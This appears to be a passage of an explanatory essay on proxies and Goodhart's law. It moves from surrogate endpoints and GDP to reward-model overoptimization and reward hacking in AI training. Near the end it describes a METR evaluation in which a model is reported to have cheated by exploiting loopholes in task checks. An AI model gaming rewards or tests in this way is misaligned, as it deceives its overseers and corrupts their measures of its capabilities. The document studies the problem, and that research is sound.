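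Pay makes such results hard to interpret. A manager who earns a bonus for a high score has a selfish reason to pursue one, even if she understands the measure's limits. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on measurement and mental effort, describes an experiment that removed this motive. The mere presence of a measure was still enough to make managers surrogate. The paper also presents evidence that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

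*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared people's brain responses to phrases about measures and phrases about strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to measures than to strategy, and regions that respond less to concrete words responded less to measures. These results are consistent with the idea that a survey score may be easier to think about than satisfaction, but they don't establish that this is why managers confuse the two.

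### Why a strong correlation isn't enough

Even if people avoid all these errors and value a proxy exactly as past data suggest they should, they can still make a terrible decision. The best-known example comes from medicine. Researchers often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome they care about. For example, they may measure tumour size because measuring survival would take years.

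People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die if their hearts often produce extra, irregular beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and selected those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly gave these patients either the drug that had worked or a placebo.

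Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

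In 1989, the year the CAST researchers stopped giving these two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion that explains what went wrong. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, state it as a condition of independence: among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on the treatment. In symbols,

P(outcome given surrogate and treatment) = P(outcome given surrogate).

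V(m) must meet this condition to work for every act. For the heart drugs, two patients with equally few extra beats must have the same risk of dying, whether a drug reduced their extra beats or they never had many.

Invented figures show how the criterion can fail while the correlation remains perfectly real.

| | Patients with frequent extra beats | Deaths among them | Deaths among other patients | Deaths overall |
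|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80% | 10% | 4% | 8.8% |
| Drug | 20% | 16% | 10% | 11.2% |

In both rows, the death rate is six percentage points lower for patients with few extra beats. The drug greatly reduces the number of patients with frequent extra beats, so someone applying the first row's death rates would expect mortality to fall to (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 4%) = 5.2%. Instead, it rises to 11.2%, because the drug also adds six points to every patient's risk through a mechanism unrelated to extra beats. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome.

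Prentice's criterion can also fail when a treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate, if some hidden factor influences both the surrogate and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a treatment that increases people's engagement in the short term but makes fewer of them stay in the long term.

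Suppose an online service has keen users, who spend ten hours a month on it and have an 80% chance of staying for a year, and casual users, who spend two hours and have a 40% chance. In these data, each additional hour is associated with a chance of staying that is five percentage points higher. The company starts sending notifications, which make everyone spend two more hours a month, and it predicts that retention will rise by ten points. But people spend more time on the service because they like it, and the extra hours prompted by notifications make them like it less. If each of those hours lowers a user's chance of staying by two points, retention falls by four points. The criterion fails because four hours a month, which used to suggest a fairly keen user, now suggests a casual user responding to notifications.

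Prentice's criterion is difficult to use in advance. To check it, researchers need data on the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people, and once they have the final outcome, they no longer need the surrogate for that trial. They can hope that a surrogate that worked for one treatment will work for similar ones. CAST suggests that the treatments have to be closely similar, since a drug that suppresses extra heartbeats may be dangerous in ways that naturally having few of them is not.

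### Combining several proxies in an index

Athey and colleagues developed a method for using several short-term measures at once. It needs two datasets, both of which include people's short-term results. The first comes from an experiment and also shows who received the treatment, but lacks long-term outcomes. The second covers other people and includes their long-term outcomes, but not whether they received the treatment.

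The researchers use the second set to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term results and background characteristics such as age. This prediction is the surrogate index. They calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages for treated and untreated people. For example, smaller classes might raise mathematics scores by four points and reading scores by two. If each point in mathematics is associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each point in reading with a rise of 0.3, the predicted effect on graduation is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) = 2.6 percentage points. The index is the same kind of conditional average as V(m), with the long-term outcome in place of utility, so its weights come from data rather than a general sense of importance.

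The answer is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: after allowing for background characteristics, the treated and untreated people in the experiment don't differ systematically. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: the short-term measures together meet Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same short-term results and background have the same long-term prospects in both sets of data.

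Using several measures makes surrogacy more plausible. In one of the paper's examples, a company judges advertisements by how many people click on them. Clicks predict sales if the advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who don't want the product. Measuring how long people then spend on the website would help the company tell the two kinds of advertisement apart. Similarly, education may raise earnings through mathematical, linguistic and social skills, and a test of only one would miss the effects of the other two.

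A proxy also needs comparability, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the same way where it is used as where that relationship was estimated. World Bank bloggers give the example of a job-training experiment in Guatemala whose analysts use Mexican records to estimate how early employment predicts later employment. Even a perfect set of surrogates could mislead the analysts if early jobs last longer in one country than in the other.

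Athey and colleagues tested the method on Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside County had compared 4,405 participants with a control group of 1,040 over nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers set Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them from its early results. They built the index using 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without looking at who had received the treatment.

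| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true figure of 6.4. It did almost as well for earnings, predicting an average gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. The effect measured so far was a poor guide because the programme helped people most in its early years. This estimate happened to be fairly close after one quarter, but then overshot. It took more than 25 quarters to come back within two standard errors of the truth.

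Companies often use a simpler method. They estimate the long-run effect on a measure from the short-run effect on the same measure, sometimes multiplying by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate". In Riverside, the right factor would have been about 1.3 after one quarter and 0.55 after six. Nobody could have known either figure without data from an earlier programme whose effects faded at the same rate.

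Because Athey and colleagues had the complete data, they could also check their assumptions. After allowing for six quarters of results, they found that treatment made almost no further difference to long-term employment (0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.8), as surrogacy requires. Comparability held less well, since people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early results and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Such a gap does not bias the estimated treatment effect if it is the same for everyone, because it cancels out when the treated group is compared with the control group. But it could have biased the estimate, and an analyst without the long-term data would not have known about it.

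The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability. When the researchers dropped surrogacy and used only the fact that a person is either employed or not, the data were consistent with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. The index's standard error of 0.6, half that of the trial, doesn't account for the risk that an assumption is false. An analyst who stopped after three quarters of data would have predicted an effect of only 4.2 points, and nothing in those data shows that six quarters are enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched the long-term results of several programmes.

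*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which of a newspaper's subscribers should receive discounts. After the first month, the index's estimates of the discounts' effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual subscriber revenue over 18 months. Discounts chosen instead to maximise revenue over the first one to six months produced no detectable improvement on the newspaper's existing policy.

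### GDP and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, is probably the most widely used proxy for how well its people live. It leaves out leisure, length of life and how evenly people share what they produce. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) estimated how much these omissions matter.

They imagined someone who will live as a random inhabitant of a country, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor or how long she will live. They then asked what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States exactly as good to her as a random life in the other country. In the simplest version of their calculation, the utility of a random life is

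life expectancy × (b + log c + v − s²/2),

where c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and s measures inequality of consumption. The constant b reflects the value of being alive. They chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. Like quality-adjusted life years, the formula multiplies length of life by its quality.

Across 13 countries with detailed household surveys, this measure of welfare had a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person on a logarithmic scale, but the median gap between the two measures was about 35%. France had 67% of American GDP per person but 92% of American welfare, because French people lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 for Americans, and had less inequality. Most of the poorer countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP per person, usually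 because their people had shorter lives.

A correlation of 0.98 is compatible with such large gaps because incomes vary so much more. GDP per person in Malawi was 1.3% of the American figure, and an error of 35% can't make Malawi look like France. Of the 78 possible pairs of countries in the sample, GDP ranks 77 in the same order as welfare does. The exception is Russia and Mexico:

| | GDP per person (US = 100) | Life expectancy | Welfare (US = 100) |
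|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 37.0 | 67.1 | 20.7 |
| Mexico | 28.6 | 74.2 | 21.9 |

Russia's GDP per person was 29% higher, a difference smaller than the typical gap between GDP and welfare. The reversal is fragile, because Russia would have come out slightly ahead if Jones and Klenow had given life expectancy about a sixth less weight. Their measure is itself a proxy, since it leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, and applies one set of preferences to everybody. When they changed the value of an American life to $5 million or $7 million, the median gap became 30% or 40% respectively, so the gap remains but its size is uncertain.

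GDP is a less reliable stand-in for welfare when comparing growth than when comparing income levels, because growth rates differ much less than incomes do. Between the early 1980s and 2005, GDP per person grew faster in India (4.05% a year) than in Britain (3.12%), but welfare grew faster in Britain (4.42% against 4.08%). Life expectancy added about the same amount to welfare growth in both countries. The difference came mainly from consumption, which fell from 97% of India's income to 77%. Indians may get some of this back later if the money went into investments that raise future consumption.

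Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* describes the same pattern in Singapore, where people work long hours and consume less than half of what the country produces. Botswana and South Africa both had about 20% of American income, which is high for developing countries, but AIDS had drastically reduced their life expectancy.

A finance minister usually chooses between possible futures for one country whose GDPs might differ by 1%, not by as much as Malawi's and France's. One of those futures may owe its extra 1% to longer working hours, and GDP counts what people produce in those hours but not the leisure they give up. The correlation of 0.98 across countries doesn't help with that choice, because it comes from differences dozens of times larger, between countries that also differ in many other ways.

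## Why does a proxy stop tracking a value when it is maximised?

A correlation describes how a proxy and a value have varied together so far. When people start choosing actions to raise the proxy, they may choose actions unlike any in the data. Researchers use the term optimisation pressure for how hard people try to raise the proxy, whether by searching more options, selecting more strictly or changing more of the world.

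### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, economists at the Bank of England thought they had found a stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. If it held, the Bank could control the growth of money by setting interest rates. The authorities removed other limits on bank lending in 1971 and began to rely on this relationship, but money grew much faster than the equations predicted. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank, wrote in a 1975 paper discussing this experience that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

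The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart was describing economic variables that had stopped moving together, while Campbell was describing people who had a reason to manipulate the number.

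The version most people now call Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that once people turn a measure into a target, it is no longer a good measure. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency.

### Four mechanisms

None of these formulations explains why the relationship breaks down. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

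A regressional failure comes from error in the measure. If a company hires whoever scores highest on an aptitude test, it selects for ability but also for luck on the day, so the new employee will probably be less able than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

An extremal failure happens when a proxy's highest values lie outside the range in which people learned how it relates to the value they care about. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for but read too low above that. Someone who has learned from ordinary storms how readings relate to damage will then underestimate the damage from the worst ones. Even with a perfect gauge, they can make the same kind of mistake if they have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves at higher speeds.

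In a causal failure, acting on the relationship changes it. A company that measures the wind at a site and then covers the site with windmills will get less power than it expected, even if it understood the original relationship perfectly, because the windmills slow the wind. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths are another example.

An adversarial failure involves other people with their own goals. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras had been a reasonable sign of progress until the officials started paying for them.

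These mechanisms often occur together. An aptitude test rewards lucky guesses from the start, but once candidates know the company uses it, they can also pay for coaching that teaches them only how to do well on the test.

### Why the best score disappoints

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let V be an option's true value and X the error in its score, so that its proxy score is

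U = V + X.

Suppose V and X are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores 3, its expected value is 1.5, because V and X add up to 3 and have the same distribution, so each contributes half of the score on average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for normal distributions in general. When both means are 0, it becomes

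E(V given U = u) = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error's standard deviation were 3, its variance would be 9 and an option scoring 3 would have an expected value of only 3 × 1/10 = 0.3.

Now suppose someone compares many options and takes the one with the highest score. With standard normal value and error, the averages are as follows:

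| Options compared | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | True value if she could select on V directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

As she compares more options, her choice gets better on average, but its value also falls further short of its score. The average shortfall is 1.09 with 10 options and 2.72 with 10,000. The option with the highest score is still her best choice, because it also has the highest expected value, but she needs to halve its score before deciding how much to pay for it.

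This reassurance depends on measuring every option equally well. Suppose one job candidate scores 3 on a short test whose error has a standard deviation of 3, and another scores 2 on a longer test whose error has a standard deviation of 1. Their expected abilities are 0.3 and 1, so the company should hire the candidate with the lower score. If it compares raw scores, it will tend to favour candidates whose ability it has measured least accurately.

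### Errors with heavy tails

The results in the table also depend on the shape of the error distribution. With normal distributions, very large errors are so rare that an extremely high score almost always reflects some real value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when large errors are more common. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

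For example, suppose the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³, while the true value is still standard normal. The error exceeds 10 one time in a thousand, but the true value exceeds 5 only about one time in 3.5 million, so options that score 10 nearly always score that high because of error. If the error were also standard normal, the most likely way to score 10 would be a value of 5 and an error of 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 and an error of 10.

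| Select options scoring at least | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

With heavy-tailed error, raising the threshold from 3 to 10 loses most of the benefit of selecting at all. At a threshold of 100, the average true value is only 0.03, barely better than an option picked at random. (With normal error, fewer than one option in a trillion would score even 10.)

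Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Then, as the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options rises without limit.

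How the error's tail compares with the value's tail matters as much as the shape of the error. Returns on financial investments, for example, are heavy-tailed, so an investor who looks for extreme results may find real ones.

Kwa and colleagues were interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, they usually subtract a penalty for changing the chatbot's behaviour too much. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

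KL = the sum, over all answers, of P(answer) × log(P(answer) / P₀(answer)),

where P₀ is the answer's original probability and P is its new one. Generating two answers each time and giving the better-scoring one produces a divergence of 0.19.

If the error is heavy-tailed, a chatbot can get a very high average reward with hardly any penalty. In the earlier distribution, an error above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A chatbot that learned to give an answer with an error that large once in every thousand replies would raise its average reward by about 15, with a divergence of only 0.02. The quality of its other 999 replies would not change.

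The researchers found no sign of this in the two reward models they tested. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 written by a chatbot, and the results mostly looked light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one it found in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, and the string was so improbable that this would produce a divergence of 13.35. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so the search could easily have missed others.

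Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are also independent of value. In another of the paper's examples, the proxy is perfectly accurate for unusually good and unusually bad options, but has large, normally distributed errors for ordinary ones. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the proxy is unbiased. But an option with an extreme score is almost certain to be ordinary, because only ordinary options have errors large enough to produce such a score.

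### When agents respond to the measure

So far we have treated the errors as fixed, with selection only determining which ones people encounter. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that selection also tends to create errors. They claim that whenever someone rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They call the result "proxy failure", and the term includes cases where true utility doesn't fall, since the failure is often only partial.

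In this account, a regulator acts on the proxy in pursuit of a goal, and agents do better if they score highly on it. The proxy can stop tracking the goal only if it is imperfect, meaning that agents can raise their scores without serving the goal. Agents don't have to intend this or even be people.

Their institutional example is teaching to the test. Suppose a teacher has ten hours, and each hour spent on the subject adds one point to pupils' knowledge and one to their test scores. An hour of exam technique adds two points to their scores and nothing to their knowledge. If nobody uses the technique, scores match knowledge exactly. Once funding depends on scores, a school may spend six hours on technique, which gives it 16 points for scores but only 4 for knowledge. A school that spends none gets 10 for both, so the test ranks the two schools in the wrong order. If other schools copy whichever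 has the highest scores, the technique will spread even among teachers who believe they are copying good teaching.

John and colleagues also cite research on a spider whose males bring females an insect wrapped in silk. A female can't see inside the parcel, so she has to judge it from the outside. Some males wrap something inedible instead, which takes fewer resources. Females accept these parcels but end the mating sooner, which reduces what males gain by cheating. Because some males cheat, a parcel is a less reliable sign of food, though still a useful one.

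The journal published the paper with about twenty commentaries, several of which question how general the account is. One argues that "failure" depends on whose goal we consider. Drug addiction is a failure for a person with long-term plans, but the reward system in her brain may be working normally. Another argues that two of the paper's biological examples, runaway sexual selection and the competition between newborn marsupials, are not failures.

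Many proxies last, which is a more serious objection for anyone choosing one. According to one commentary, people's rules of thumb rely on proxies too, but feedback doesn't make them fail, perhaps because regulator and agent want the same thing. A cook can keep judging whether bread is done by its colour, because the bread doesn't react to being judged. Biologists' models of signalling differ on whether agents will keep eroding a signal, and another commentary attributes this to the models' assumptions. Signals can stay reliable if faking them would take too many resources, which is presumably why employers still find a medical degree informative.

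John and colleagues can reply that they claim only that a pressure exists, which other forces may outweigh. That makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. A school inspector who needs to know how quickly test scores will lose their meaning would have to find out how much teachers gain from a higher score and how easily they can get one without teaching.

### Measuring the decline

It is hard to measure how a proxy diverges from a value, because researchers use proxies when they can't easily measure the value itself. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem by using a reward model in place of human judgement. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the numbers that a program learns in training. The researchers used it to compare pairs of answers, then used the results to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised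 a chatbot's answers against a proxy model and scored those answers with the gold model.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself to produce answers that the proxy model scores highly. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

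best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d).

Here α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly it later declines. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance all the improvement is gone. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak when the proxy model chose the best of about 150 answers, and would return to its starting level when it chose the best of about 24 million.

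Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which makes it less likely that the formula fits only the data used to choose it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy models did little better than guessing.

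Regressional error can't explain a fall in true value, because under the assumptions behind the researchers' formula, the expected true value always rises with the proxy score. The researchers therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length when answers have become far too long. Before the decline, quality was rising more slowly than the proxy score, and the researchers attribute part of that shortfall to regressional error.

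The decline puzzled Kwa and colleagues, because light-tailed errors that are independent of value shouldn't cause one. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since the features that fool a reward model may also make an answer worse. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the public ones Kwa and colleagues tested.

The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment can't reveal cases in which people themselves prefer an answer that merely looks good. Gao and colleagues also thought their chatbots, which were from the GPT-3 generation, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve is also a good fit for methods that learn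 from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. That study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to ones written by people.

### Walking into a fence

Chatbots are too complicated for anyone to see exactly where a proxy goes wrong. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used small artificial worlds, including grids, cliffs and branching trees, where they could calculate the true value of every policy. For each world they drew a true reward function and a second one at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then increased the optimisation pressure from almost none, which gives a nearly random policy, towards the level that gives the best policy for the proxy.

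In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as the proxy was optimised harder. In the rest it never fell, so a decline is not inevitable, even for a proxy that contains a large random component. The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers generated their worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in hospitals or schools.

One explanation is geometric. We can represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies then form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through it. Improving a policy means moving in the direction of the reward until we reach a side, then sliding along that side.

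Similarly, suppose a walker in a fenced field wants to go as far north as possible, but her compass points 60 degrees too far east. She follows it for 100 metres, which takes her 50 metres north, and reaches a straight fence that runs from north-west to south-east. The compass still points mostly east, so she can go further in its direction only by following the fence south-east. After 40 metres along the fence she has lost 28 metres of her progress north, and after 80 metres she is south of where she started.

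Her compass was equally wrong for the whole walk, but the error only slowed her down until she met the fence. If it had pointed only 30 degrees too far east, she would have turned north-west at the fence and kept making progress. This is why, in the experiments, proxies closer to the true reward were less likely to cause a decline. More optimisation pressure makes a decline more likely because the policy reaches more sides of the shape, and each side can turn it in a worse direction.

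### Correlated proxies

To say that maximising a proxy has gone wrong, we need to define both "proxy" and "going wrong". If someone maximised the exact opposite of what she wanted, the result would be terrible, but nobody would call what she maximised a proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both terms by comparison with a base policy, such as the way people ordinarily drive.

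A reward function is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. If this happens with a policy that is optimal for the proxy, the proxy is hackable.

In one simulation of motorway traffic, a few self-driving cars can influence the flow of human drivers. The goal is to reduce total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a program trained to maximise average speed learned to block the slip road with its cars so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely.

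Suppose 90 cars are travelling along the motorway at 50 miles an hour and 10 are joining it at 20, so the average speed is 47. If a self-driving car blocks the slip road, the 90 cars speed up to 60 and the 10 stop completely. The average speed rises to 54, but the ten people in the stopped cars never arrive.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five simulated tasks. In each, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but maximising the proxy gave a much lower true reward than the base policy did. The table gives the true reward in each case (higher is better).

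| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | Base policy | After maximising the proxy | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts saving money on insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
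| Chatbot answers | Uses a smaller, less reliable reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards the robot for standing where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The last column shows that improvement was possible in all four tasks where the researchers could test for it. For the chatbot, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too, so they didn't train a chatbot on it.

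Researchers already knew most of these tasks as examples of reward hacking, so the results don't show how common it is. They do show that a correlation guarantees little, because it covers only what happens under the base policy. Drivers under that policy hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, and the proxy can be wrong by any amount about things that almost never happen. Under this definition, whether something counts as reward hacking also depends on the choice of base policy. The blocked slip road is worse than ordinary driving, but it might count as an improvement if the base policy produced a traffic jam.

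### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Researchers also use proxies to measure AI systems. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its standard software tasks. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

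METR usually counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but R&D World reports that its confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

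The time horizon relies on another proxy, which is whether the model's work passes a check at the end of each task. If a model tries to do the work, passing is good evidence that it can. A model that looks for loopholes can pass without the skill the task is supposed to test, so counting cheating as success probably makes the estimated time horizon too high. Counting cheating as failure may make the estimate too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to finish the task honestly.

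METR was less able to tell how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was than it had been with earlier models, though nothing here shows that the model itself was less capable. The two estimates that treat every attempt the same way differ by a factor of more than 20. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any attempt that used a loophole METR missed still counts as a success.

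## When does maximising a proxy leave things worse than before?

A proxy can stop tracking a value without doing harm. For example, the applicant with the best test score may be less able than the score suggests but still much better than one picked at random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a simple mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) to find out when maximising a proxy is worse than doing nothing. They designed it for the case of a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. Neth applies the model to anyone who maximises a proxy, and argues that its central condition is the wrong one.

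### Happiness, beauty and a budget

In the model, a state is again a list of numbers, one for each attribute, and each attribute has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach. Every state has a cost, and because resources are limited, people can bring about only the states that fit within a fixed budget. True utility depends on all the attributes, and the proxy depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute while the others stay the same increases both true utility and cost, and also increases the proxy if the proxy includes that attribute. True utility, the proxy and cost are all continuous, so small changes in a state have small effects on them.

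Neth's main example has two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below 0. True utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of an attribute uses twice as much of the budget as the one before, so the best plan is to divide the budget evenly. This makes x and y about 3.32 each, for a true utility of 6.64.

Beauty is hard to measure, so suppose people maximise x alone. They get the highest possible x by letting y fall to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 units of the budget for x, which reaches 4.25. True utility is then also 4.25, which is a loss of 1.75 for people who started at (3, 3), worth 6, and a gain of 0.25 for people who started at (2, 2), worth 4.

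The model doesn't specify a route to the final state. One natural route from (3, 3) is to raise x until the budget runs out, and then to give up beauty in exchange for more happiness:

| x (the proxy) | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first x rises without reducing y. After that, the first unit of y that people give up adds 0.42 units of x, the second adds 0.17, and the third adds only 0.08. People who start at (2, 2) and follow the same plan reach (4, 2), where true utility is 6, and then move through the last two rows of the table. They end with slightly more true utility than they started with, but they would have gained 2 if they had stopped at (4, 2).

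### Why omitted attributes end at their minimum

Beauty falls to its lower bound in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every attribute that the proxy omits also falls to its lower bound whenever maximising the proxy leads to a final state.

To prove this, suppose the final state left some omitted attribute above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly wouldn't change the proxy, which doesn't depend on it, but would make the state cost less. People could then spend the saving on an attribute that the proxy does include, raising the proxy without exceeding the budget, so the original state can't have maximised the proxy. At (4, 2), for instance, people have spent the whole budget of 20, but lowering y from 2 to 1 frees two units, which is enough to raise x to 4.17.

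The argument relies on several assumptions:

- Lowering an omitted attribute always frees some resources.
- Cost is continuous, so even a tiny saving is enough to pay for a small increase somewhere else.
- People can change one attribute without changing the others.
- Raising an attribute that the proxy includes always raises the proxy.

The result holds however people search for the highest proxy, and its proof doesn't involve true utility. Neth points out that the result therefore also covers correlated proxies, even if people care only about x and maximise only y.

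In a published review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), a referee noted that its assumptions about attributes always raising cost and utility were "doing a lot of work". In the referee's paraphrase, if moving in one direction always makes room for gains in other directions, an optimal agent will move as far in that direction as it can. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already made the same point informally, observing that a system will often push variables to extreme values if its objective doesn't mention them.

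Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If neither attribute can go below 0, maximising y leads to (0, 5), which is also the best feasible state, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much true utility.

### Compactness

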